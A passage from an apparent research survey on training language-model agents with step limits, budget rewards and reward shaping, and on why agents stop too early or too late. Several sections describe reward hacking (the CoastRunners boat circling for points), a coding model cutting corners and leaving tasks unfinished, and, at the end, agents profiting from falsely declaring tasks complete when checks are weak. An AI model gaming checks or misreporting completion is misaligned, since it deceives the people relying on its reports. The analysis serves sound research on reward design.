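| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary training helped on all four benchmarks with the full limit, but with a quarter of the turns it made the agent worse on three and no better on the fourth. A model twice the size got worse on all four. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but every turn in the other two benchmarks is a complete submission, so an agent could in principle solve any of those tasks in one.

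To see what training had changed, Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 next actions from each of the trained and untrained models in the same situations. They scored each action by its exact value on FrozenLake and by the number of tests the program passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT. But right after an error that the researchers had introduced, its actions were better in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations, respectively. When the models continued from those errors to the end, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. On DeepCoder-MT, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained model 22.9%.

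So training mainly taught the agents to recover from mistakes, as one would expect if a generous limit gives little reward for getting each attempt right. The evidence that individual actions got worse is weaker. The values on FrozenLake include a discount of 0.95 per step, so a longer but equally safe route counts as a worse action even though it earns the same training reward. On DeepCoder-MT, a submission that passes few tests may still provide useful information for the next one.

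The agent performed worse under a tighter limit because training had rewarded it only for doing well with the full number of turns. It learned to do that, but the best strategy for the full limit was the wrong one for a shorter limit. Telling it how many turns remained was not enough, because it had never practiced with a smaller total.

BudgetMix provides that practice by picking a random limit for each group of runs, from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns, and stating it in the prompt. Runs that exceed the limit score zero but are still included in the training update. Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training with a fixed limit by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the turns, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. With the full limit, the average gain was about 1.3 points, so the improvement under tight limits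 did not make longer runs worse. In the comparison of individual actions, training with BudgetMix improved the agent's choices.

Rewarding each step according to its exact value also helped on FrozenLake, but developers can rarely compute such values for realistic tasks. BudgetMix needs no extra information about the task. It teaches an agent to use a small number of turns well, but not to quit before the limit, because an agent that has not yet succeeded gains nothing by giving up under any limit BudgetMix samples.

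### Search agents and the number of turns

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, varied the step limit for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a model with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 search turns and tested each version with all four limits. The prompt did not mention a limit. For Search-R1, a method that rewards only the final answer, average accuracy over five question sets was as follows:

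| Limit in training | Accuracy with 4 turns | Accuracy with 32 turns | Average searches with 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 21.0% | 44.8% | 4.0 |
| 16 | 36.0% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| 32 | 22.1% | 43.3% | 5.4 |

The agent trained with 32 turns lost about half its accuracy when it was limited to four. It could not detect that the limit had changed, and many of its runs probably ended before it gave an answer. The accuracy of the agent trained with four turns did not change when it had 32, because it still averaged fewer than two searches.

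A higher limit does not reliably teach an agent to search longer. The agent trained with a limit of 16 searched less than the one trained with a limit of 8. Two of the other three training methods produced agents that averaged only one to three searches whatever the limit, and a tighter limit reduced their performance only slightly. Raising the training limit also did not improve Search-R1's accuracy, even when the test allowed the agent as many searches as training had. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training on long runs and note that agents can answer almost all of these questions within eight searches. The results therefore support matching the limit to the task's difficulty, but not a general preference for short limits.

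### Wrapping up too early

An agent can also stop too early because it wrongly predicts a cut-off. In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model kept track of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition's researchers found that the model summarized its work and made quicker decisions as it neared the end of the window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

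*The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, often giving a precise but wrong number. Cognition stopped the model from rushing by turning on a test feature that allowed a window of one million tokens, while capping actual use at 200,000. The model then believed it had plenty of room. Since only the apparent room had grown, the fix suggests that the model's belief caused the rushing.

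Stopping early can be rational for an agent that underestimates how many steps it has left. Suppose a coding agent has a draft that is correct with probability 0.5, and ten more steps of testing and repair would raise this to 0.9. If the agent is cut off before it submits, it gets no reward. It should do the extra work only if it thinks the chance of having ten steps left is above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. An agent that wrongly puts this chance at 40% will submit the untested draft because its estimate is wrong, even though its stopping rule is sound.

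Training would reward an agent for submitting before the limit if it scored cut-off runs as zero, but not if it discarded them. None of these accounts traces Sonnet 4.5's behavior to a particular reward, though Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that the model learned its habits from training inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

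## What happens when every step carries a cost or a bonus?

A penalty on every step gives an agent a reason to stop sooner, whereas a step limit only cuts runs off. But if the penalty is too large, the agent will accept a bad ending to avoid further penalties. If each step earns a bonus instead, the agent may never finish.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates this with a small grid, which the course notes *MDP* reproduce:

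| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | exit: +1 |
| | wall | | exit: −1 |
| start | | | |

Entering either exit ends the run and gives the reward shown. Every other move gives a fixed reward r, which is −0.04 in the textbook. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that would hit the wall or the edge stays where it is. Without a discount, the best policy depends on r as follows.

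| Reward per move | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.65 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is the losing one |
| −1.65 to −0.45 | Take the losing exit only where the winning one is much farther away |
| −0.45 to −0.022 | Always aim for the winning exit, but risk a slip into the losing one where the safe way is slow |
| −0.022 to 0 | Aim for the winning exit and take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

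The threshold of −1.65 comes from the square to the left of the losing exit, which is one move from the losing exit and two from the winning exit. If moves never slipped, heading for the winning exit would earn r + 1 and taking the losing exit would earn −1, so the agent should take the losing exit once r falls below −2. With slips, the longer route takes more steps on average and is riskier, which moves the threshold to −1.65.

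The threshold of −0.022 comes from the bottom-right corner. Moving left is the direct way out, but it has a 10% chance of slipping up into the losing exit. The safe way is to push down against the edge until a slip carries the agent left, which takes ten moves on average. Counting everything that follows, the safe way takes 19.3 moves on average, while moving left first takes 10.3. Slipping into the losing exit turns a certain +1 into −1, so a 10% chance of it lowers the expected reward by 0.2. Saving nine moves makes up for that loss only if the penalty per move is more than about 0.022.

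When r is positive and there is no discount, the bonuses add up without limit, so even a tiny bonus keeps the agent from leaving. A discount weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100r, so the bonus has to be above roughly 0.01 to beat an exit reward of 1.

### Agents that never finish, or finish too soon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned not to finish a boat race. OpenAI trained it to play the game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. Finishing the race would have earned less, so the agent's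 behavior is a wrong optimum.

A reward can also include a per-step bonus or cost by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. When the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, D is 0.5, so the agent earns 0.69 per step with the first formula and −0.69 with the second.

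Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the sign of the reward alone can then determine when the agent stops. Positive rewards create a *survival bias*, in which the agent gains by keeping the run going, whether or not the expert would. This helps a walking robot that must not fall, but it hurts on a task the agent should finish quickly. Negative rewards create a *termination bias*, in which the agent gains by ending the run, even by falling over. Both biases arise because training programs usually assign zero reward to everything after a run ends. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the ended state as well, by comparing how the agent's runs end with how the expert's do.

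### Rewarding progress without moving the stopping point

Developers often want to reward progress, because an agent that earns nothing until it succeeds learns slowly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns each situation a number called its potential, Φ, and adds to the reward for each step

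γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem that this addition preserves the set of best policies. The addition is also essentially the only extra reward based on single steps that does so in every task.

Without a discount, a potential-based reward adds the new potential and subtracts the old one at each step, so the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). A loop that returns to its starting point therefore adds nothing. DeepMind (2020) attributed the CoastRunners failure to the reward for hitting targets, which changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

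The total still includes the potential of the last situation, which can change when an agent should stop. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 only if all ten tests pass, and its potential is the share of tests that pass. It started with no tests passing and now has six. It can give up now or attempt a rewrite that will pass all ten with probability 0.2 and otherwise break everything. Under the original reward, the rewrite is worth 0.2 and giving up is worth nothing. With shaping, giving up earns 0.6. The rewrite earns 2 if it works, 1 for success and 1 for the increase in potential, so it is worth only 0.4 and the agent should now give up.

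Setting the potential to zero wherever a run can end fixes this problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but the potential added by the final step is never subtracted, because no step follows it. With a final potential of zero, the coding agent loses the 0.6 it had collected if it gives up, and the rewrite is again better by 0.2. A similar condition applies to runs that end at a fixed step limit.

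Setting the final potential to zero also removes some of the benefit of shaping. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when the only reward is for reaching the goal, this correction gives every run that misses the goal the same total. The paper keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee to learn faster. In group-relative training, the correction removes the benefit entirely if the algorithm scores whole runs without a discount. All runs in a group start from the same situation, so shaping adds the same constant to each run's total, and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

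An ordinary step cost is a form of potential-based shaping that violates the requirement that the potential be zero at the end of a run. With γ = 0.95 and a potential of 1 everywhere, including at the end, shaping adds 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 to the reward at each step. This cost would not change the best policy in a task that never ended, but when an agent can end the run, it favors stopping because the agent avoids all later costs. A step cost is therefore useful when the reward would otherwise give no reason to quit. Correct potential-based shaping can help when an agent fails to learn the best policy, but if endless persistence is best under the original reward, it remains best under the shaped reward.

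### Budget rewards for language-model agents

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways to make an agent's reward depend on a budget. They trained two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid and handles objects. The budgets covered turns, tool calls or tokens in AppWorld, and only turns in BabyAI. They trained a separate agent for each environment and type of budget.

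The prompt gave the total budget, and after every turn the agent learned how much was left. For AppWorld, the researchers chose six training budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of the number of turns used by an agent trained on success alone. For the larger model, these budgets ranged from 10 to 29 turns. With most of the rewards, the agent could exceed its budget during training, and the excess then affected its reward.

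Six of the rewards cover the main options. R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and C is the amount spent divided by the budget.

- **Trunc** ends the run at the budget and pays R.
- **Gate** lets the run continue, but pays R only if C is at most 1, and otherwise 0.
- **Gate-Neg** pays R if C is at most 1, and otherwise −1, even for a success.
- **Linear-Cost** pays R − min(1, C/2), so spending costs something from the first action.
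- **Sigmoid-Gate** pays R within the budget. Beyond it, the reward is R minus a penalty of 2/(1 + e^(−2(C − 1))) − 1, which rises smoothly from 0 toward 1.
- **Dual** subtracts two penalties from runs that exceed the budget. One is half of C − 1, up to a maximum of 0.5. The other is a fixed price, also at most 0.5, which the algorithm raises when more than 5% of runs at that budget overspend and lowers when fewer do.

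The table shows the value of each reward when the budget is 20 turns. The figures for Dual use its highest price. The last column gives mean regret. A mean regret of 3 means that an agent succeeds within its budget 3 percentage points less often, on average, than the best of the ten methods at that budget.

| Reward | Success in 10 turns | Failure in 10 turns | Success in 30 turns | Failure in 30 turns | Mean regret |
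|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | cut off at 20 | cut off at 20 | 7.56 |

Agents trained with Gate-Neg, the harshest, generally stayed within budget most often, but they succeeded less often than agents trained with Gate. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 40% chance of finishing in time if it continues and a 60% chance of overspending. Under Gate, continuing is worth 0.4 and stopping is worth 0, so it should continue. Under Gate-Neg, which penalizes overspending, continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it should stop. It then never overspends, but it loses the 40% of runs that would have succeeded. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents trained with Gate-Neg may hesitate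 near the limit for this reason. At 16% of the budgets, however, Gate-Neg had the highest success rate of all ten methods.

Gate-Neg, unlike Gate, gives an agent a reason to quit, but mean regret understates this benefit because it doesn't count wasted turns. An agent that quits a hopeless task after three turns scores the same as one that runs far over its budget. However, an agent can also avoid Gate-Neg's penalty by falsely declaring the task complete within budget, which earns 0 just as quitting does, and none of these rewards is higher for an honest report of failure.

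Gate and Trunc both give a reward of 1 for a success within budget and 0 otherwise, and mean regret measures the same outcome. The same policy is therefore best under both, but agents learned it less well under Trunc, where regret was more than twice as high. Gate keeps all of the steps in training when a run exceeds its budget, so the algorithm can also discourage what the agent did after that point. The comparison supports letting runs finish, although Trunc saves the computing time that the extra steps take.

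If Dual's small lead over Gate is real, it must also come from easier learning. When every run in a group exceeds the budget, Gate gives them all a reward of 0 and the group produces no update, while Dual still ranks them by how far they went over. But the lead is only 0.4 points, and most of the comparisons used a single training run per method. When the researchers repeated training with a different penalty, the results differed by about ten points at some budgets. The data therefore do not establish how the leading rewards rank.

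The stronger budget rewards clearly beat training on success alone, partly because agents did more work in each turn. With a budget of 10 turns, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, compared with about 1 for the agent trained on success alone. With a budget of 32 turns, agents trained with those three rewards made only 1.5 to 1.6. The improvements also held on harder AppWorld tasks and on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks the agents had not trained on.

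Gate, like BudgetMix, gives an agent no reason to quit before the limit. Linear-Cost does, because it penalizes each turn. With a budget of ten turns, the penalty is 0.05 per turn, the same as the penalty per attempt in the running example. With a budget of 29 turns, it falls to about 0.017, and the agent in that example should give up after 13 failures instead of seven. To the agent, a larger stated budget therefore means a smaller penalty per turn as well as more turns.

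### What large developers charge for

According to Lamb and colleagues, Gate-Neg comes from the training of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each level of effort, using a reward that drops abruptly at a limit, and then trained one model to imitate all the experts.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used a gradual penalty. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and training subtracts from the reward

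min(C_max, k(b) × number of reasoning tokens / L),

where L is a reference length, C_max is the largest possible deduction, and the price k(b) falls exponentially as the effort level rises. The algorithm compares answers only with others at the same effort level. The penalty applies to right and wrong answers alike, so the model has a reason to stop on questions it can't solve.

Below the maximum deduction, the rational stopping rule applies. If every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.01, the model should stop once another 1,000 would add less than one percentage point to its chance of success. Xu and colleagues assume that the benefit of further reasoning shrinks exponentially, so each equal increase in the effort level adds the same amount to the best length. They present this as an approximation, partly because the wording of the instruction can itself change how the model reasons.

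In tests on eight reasoning benchmarks, raising the effort level from 25 to 100 made answers two to three times as long. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex 2025, which contains very hard mathematics problems, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For coding agents, more effort always led to longer runs, but not always to more success. These results show that a penalty per token can control how long a model works, but they do not show whether the model uses fewer tokens on questions it cannot answer.

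Once a run reaches the maximum deduction, further tokens add no penalty, so the agent again has no reason to give up. In the running example, suppose the total penalty could not exceed 0.60. After seven failures the penalty is 0.35, so continuing forever can add at most 0.25. On average it would add 0.23, because a solvable task may succeed before the penalty reaches its maximum. The agent still believes the task is solvable with probability 0.24, which is slightly more than the average added penalty, so it should never give up. If the penalty kept growing, the agent would stop at this point. Linear-Cost has a similar maximum, which it reaches at twice the budget.

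Some developers apply the per-step penalty only to successful runs. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, the penalty for tool calls applied to all runs in training for knowledge work, but only to correct runs in training for tool use and search. The narrower penalty favors efficient successes without encouraging an agent to abandon a difficult search. It also removes the penalty for failed runs. If the penalty of 0.05 per attempt in the running example applied only to successes, an eighth attempt would earn 0.60 if it worked and lose nothing if it failed. The agent should keep trying until the twentieth attempt, when even a success would earn nothing.

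*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and penalizes stopping early on a wrong answer. It trains a controller to guide a model's reasoning. According to the paper, penalizing only budget overruns would teach the controller to end work on unsolved questions. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore highest, at 0, when the model uses almost exactly its budget, and negative when it uses much more or much less. This discourages quitting when further work would help, but on an impossible question it also favors using up the budget over stopping. In the running example, an agent that had a budget of 20 attempts and gave up after seven failures would leave 65% of its budget unused and be penalized, even though it stopped at the right time.

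## Why do agents answer before they have enough evidence?

A penalty on each step can make it rational for an agent to guess, but agents also guess when the penalty for looking further is close to zero. Without a penalty, an agent that interprets its evidence correctly never loses by gathering more, because it can still give its earlier answer. An outcome reward alone therefore gives such an agent no reason to answer early.

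In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems with missing facts and let them ask for one fact at a time. The models often answered before they had collected enough facts to determine the answer. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Models that asked a bad first question but kept asking ended up with enough information almost as often as those that started well.

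Stronger models do this too. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on tasks where the best product was deep in the search results. In all 50 of its failed runs on these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable but inferior product without going past the first of 88 pages. Reading 88 pages takes effort, so some of these early stops may be reasonable. Neither study controlled how its models were trained, so neither shows whether the reward caused the early stopping.

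### What a lucky guess teaches

Sin and colleagues did control the training. Suppose that in their cup game, the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the hidden red cylinder, leaving cups 2 and 4. Their outcome-reward training multiplied the reward by 0.999 at each step, so guessing now is worth 0.5 on average, while lifting another cup first is worth 0.999.

Suppose eight runs have reached this point. Four guess, and two of the guesses are right. The other four lift another cup and then answer correctly. With six successes and two failures, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the two lucky guesses get as much credit as the four answers based on evidence. In the two runs that guessed wrong, the update also discourages the useful lifts of cups 1 and 3, because every action in a run gets the same advantage.

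This misplaced credit alone doesn't explain early answers, although Sin and colleagues attribute them to it. The four guesses have an average advantage of −0.58 and the four careful runs +0.58, so luck should even out over enough runs and GRPO should learn to lift another cup, unless something else weakens the signal.

An agent may answer too early because it misreads what it finds. If it answers correctly only 55% of the time even after the extra lift, looking is only 5 percentage points more accurate than guessing. The agent then needs about 200 runs with looking and 200 with guessing before the difference is as large as its sampling error.

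The agent may also look too rarely for training to reinforce looking. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models, answered on 87% of the turns where it lacked sufficient evidence in the cup game and two similar tabletop tasks. If it had an independent 13% chance of looking on each such turn, it would look three times in a row in about one in 450 runs. In one of these tasks, matching buttons to the lamps they light, two of the three models never gathered sufficient evidence before training.

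The results for GRPO fit both explanations. It cut early answers on the tabletop tasks from 45% to 25% of such turns for Qwen3.5-4B, but left them at 77% for Qwen3-VL-4B and raised them from 87% to 89% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3.5-4B already looked more often before this training. It also seems to read evidence better. After a different kind of training, described below, 87% of its answers with sufficient evidence on these tasks were correct, compared with 56% and 52% for the other two. But these explanations are probably incomplete, because PPO lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 3.6 points on the tasks it trained on.

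All three models answered too early before this training began, so the outcome reward did not create the habit in these experiments, but it mostly failed to remove it.

### Rewarding each step by the evidence

Sin and colleagues' remedy, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), uses the fact that the simulator running a training puzzle knows its rules. It works as follows:

1. The simulator lists every possible hidden answer and removes those that conflict with what the agent has observed. This gives the *exact posterior*, the probability of each answer given all the evidence so far.
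2. A program called the teacher values each action. An answer is worth the logarithm of its chance of being right. Looking is worth the average value of the situations it could lead to, minus a small charge for the delay.
3. The teacher converts these values into probabilities, with better actions getting higher ones.
4. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it.
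5. At each point in a run, the agent samples several alternative turns, and the update favors those that score above the others' average.

With two cups left, guessing is worth ln 0.5 = −0.693. Lifting another cup is worth ln 0.98 = −0.020, where 0.98 is the teacher's discount for one step. The teacher divides the difference of 0.673 by a temperature of 0.1, so it strongly prefers lifting. It answers with probability 1/(1 + e^6.73), or about 0.0012, split equally between the two cups. Naming cup 4 therefore has a probability of about 0.0006 and a reward of −7.42, while the reward for lifting another cup is almost exactly 0.

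The table compares this with the outcome reward and with a score from a judge, a second language model that knows where the cylinder is. Before each action, the agent lists the cups it considers possible, and the judge scores the list by the fraction that is correct.

| Cups the agent lists | Action | Outcome reward | Judge's score | RLVB reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lifts cup 2 | comes later | 1/2 | 0.00 |
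| All four | Lifts cup 2 | comes later | 1/4 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 4 | Names cup 4 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 | −7.42 |
| 4 only | Names cup 4 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | −7.42 |

The judge gives an agent that lists only cup 4 a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 1/2, the same as for the honest list, so the judge's score does not reward the agent for reporting uncertainty. The RLVB reward is the same wherever the cylinder turns out to be.

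### Did the agents learn to wait?

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which process both images and text, on a set of seven tasks called HiddenGames. The two benchmarks not used in training were Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a picture up to 35 times and then must choose the right answer from a list. RoboQuest consists of robot tasks in simulated kitchens.

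Evidence counts as sufficient when the exact posterior probability of the most probable answer is at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so evidence there counts as sufficient when the agent has observed everything the task requires. The table shows averages over the three models, and its last two columns omit a few tasks in which sufficiency could not be measured.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after RLVB | Runs answered with sufficient evidence, before | Runs answered with sufficient evidence, after RLVB |
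|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% | 0.4% | 12% |
| RoboQuest | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 36% | 74% |

GRPO slightly improved accuracy on the training tasks, so its overall drop came from the other two benchmarks. PPO's accuracy fell on all three. RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points on average. Adding a judge's scores to PPO's outcome reward raised it by 7.9 points.

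The gain from RLVB came from agents waiting for more evidence before they answered. Sin and colleagues split the gain into a part due to answering with more evidence and a part due to answering better with the same evidence. The first part was +26.7 points on HiddenGames and +31.8 on RoboQuest, and the second was −8.5 and +0.3. The trained agents did not choose more informative steps either.

RLVB made the agents more likely to act on their own stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's list still named several answers, untrained models that wrote such lists answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Rewarding one model only for the accuracy of its list barely changed its accuracy on HiddenGames (24.6%, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model with a list), so better reporting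 was no substitute for rewarding the action.

Instructions do not fix this, since the prompts already told the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar mismatch between judgment and action in agents that query an unreliable source. Permission to answer without evidence made one model stop earlier, regardless of what it had found. It answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions whose source would have started working after three failures.

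RLVB and GRPO differ in more than the reward. RLVB agents also wrote lists, which alone added 3.8 points on average, and the teacher chose some of the moves in their training runs. But training agents only to imitate the teacher's moves in games it won helped much less than RLVB did. Those agents reached accuracies of 28.4%, 17.1% and 38.4% on the three benchmarks.

### From too early to too late

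The RLVB reward penalizes a guess between two cups by 7.42, but a step that adds no evidence by only about 0.2 in most tasks. On the HiddenGames tasks that require an answer, the share of runs that ended without one rose from 7% to 19%. Almost all of these runs were in Minesweeper, where the agents' steps rarely produced enough evidence.

A variant that collected new runs before every update went further and ended half of its runs on these tasks without an answer. In one maze task, where the agent must find which of three rooms contains a key, 90 of its 100 runs ended this way. In 89 of them, all three rooms were still possible after 64 turns. Guessing a room on the last turn would have been right about a third of the time, and under the outcome reward a guess could not have scored lower than no answer.

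The larger limit is that RLVB needs a simulator that can compute the posterior. The developer must therefore know how likely each hidden answer is at the start and how likely each observation is under each answer. These probabilities are known for many puzzles, but not for a web search or a bug in a large program. The improvement on RoboQuest suggests that a habit learned in puzzles can carry over to tasks without a computable posterior.

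### Questions whose answers go unused

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to ask for information and give an explanation similar to the one about misread evidence. An informative question earns credit only if the agent uses the reply, and the agent can learn to use replies only if its questions produce informative ones. The paper proves, under several technical assumptions, that when both abilities are weak, each update improves them by an amount at most proportional to their current levels. An agent that starts out poor at both can therefore stay that way for many updates.

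One of their tests used MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or other medical answer. The researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy by 10.75 points before outcome-reward training but by only 5.5 points afterward. Training made the agent more accurate but less dependent on what the patient told it. MediQ makes it easy to answer without relying on the patient's replies. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model could answer 60% to 70% of MediQ cases from the opening information alone.

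Zou and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require an exact posterior. They label a question +1 if the reply contains new information and −1 if it does not, then shift credit within each run from the questions labeled −1 to those labeled +1. On MediQ, this raised accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary PPO to 57.3%. Adding labels for whether the agent's confidence moved toward the right answer raised accuracy to 61.3%, but those labels require knowing the answer during training.

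The method beat ordinary PPO in 27 of 28 comparisons, but the size of the gains is uncertain. When the researchers flipped half the labels at random, which removes all the information in them, the method still scored 30.3% on one task, compared with 18.3% for ordinary PPO. Differences of around ten points may therefore be due to chance. The study measured how informative the questions were, but did not directly measure whether the agents stopped too early.

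### Search agents

Outcome-reward training can make an agent stop searching altogether. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a search agent trained this way skipped searching in 0.5% of runs after 300 updates and in all runs after 400. Accuracy peaked at 30.9% at 200 updates, then fell to 26.0% at 300 and 21.8% at 400. This was failed learning, since the earlier policy earned more reward. The share of runs that produced a final answer rose from half at 300 updates to 99% once the searching stopped, so the agent may have learned to finish more reliably while no longer gathering information.

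Other search agents became more careful after training. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents trained by reinforcement learning with an untrained model. Another language model judged whether the search results were clear and sufficient. The untrained model answered without ever finding such results in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. Part of this drop reflects a general reluctance to answer. The trained agents answered less often at every level of evidence, and in 8.5% of runs they found good evidence but gave no answer, compared with 3.0% for the untrained model.

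The questions used in training can also lead agents to stop too early. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search agents on questions where secondary pages repeated a claim that the primary source did not support. The agents reached the primary source in 53% to 72% of runs with one such page, but in only 20% to 31% with eight. The repeated pages filled the top search results, and the agents stopped there. When they reached the primary source, they usually weighed it properly. *EchoSpec* points out that ordinary training questions never reward an agent for searching past such repetition. If the first few pages are always right in training, stopping after them earns the full reward, so even an agent that learned perfectly would not learn to look further.

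## What happens when the check for completion can be fooled?

An agent that stops too early usually loses reward, because unfinished work earns none. This depends on the *completion check*, the test, program or model that decides whether a finished run earns the reward. If the check sometimes passes unfinished work, the agent may get more reward from a *false completion*, which means stopping and declaring success before the task is done.

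### When an early declaration pays

Suppose an agent knows that its work is unfinished. The check passes finished work with probability t and unfinished work with probability f, and a pass earns 1. Further work would finish the task with probability p and costs k. The agent can expect to earn:

- f if it declares success now
- pt + (1 − p)f − k if it does the further work and then declares success

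The second amount is larger when

p(t − f) > k.

With p = 0.5, t = 0.95 and k = 0.2, the choice depends on f as follows.

| f | Declare success now | Work first | p(t − f) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Work first |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.175 | Declare success now |

The best choice switches from working to declaring success at once when f rises above 0.55, even if the agent can try again after a failure. If p and k stay the same, an agent that works until it finishes earns t − k/p = 0.55 on average, so declaring success at once earns more whenever f is higher than that. The optimum is then wrong, since an agent that learns perfectly from this reward will stop early.

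Even if the check is weak, the agent should do further work whenever t is greater than f, provided the work carries no penalty or risk. A step limit can make it better to stop early even without a step penalty. With f = 0.6 and no step penalty, working first earns 0.775 on average if the agent stays within the limit. If hitting the limit scores zero, declaring success now is better when the further work has more than a 23% chance of hitting it.

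False completions can also happen with a good check, so they don't prove that an agent has learned to exploit it. Suppose the agent assigns probability u to its work already being finished, and further work can't damage finished work. Continuing is then worthwhile only if (1 − u)p(t − f) exceeds k. With f = 0.05 and u = 0.6, the left side is 0.18, which does not exceed k, so the agent should declare success even though it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

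In the running example, each attempt reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and the agent should give up after seven failures. Suppose the agent can falsely declare success, and the check accepts a false claim with probability f and always accepts finished work. The agent should then make another attempt only if 0.2 × q(n) × (1 − f) exceeds 0.05, where q(n) is its belief after n failures that the task is solvable.

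| f | Failures before the agent should stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

With f = 0.6, the agent should declare success without trying. Whenever f is above zero, it should also falsely declare success after a failed run, because admitting failure earns no reward.

Group-relative training can strongly reinforce false declarations of success on tasks that the agent cannot yet do. If all eight runs in a group score zero, the group produces no update. If one run passes the check with a false declaration, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the agent learns from the hardest tasks to declare success falsely.

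### Tests that miss the fault

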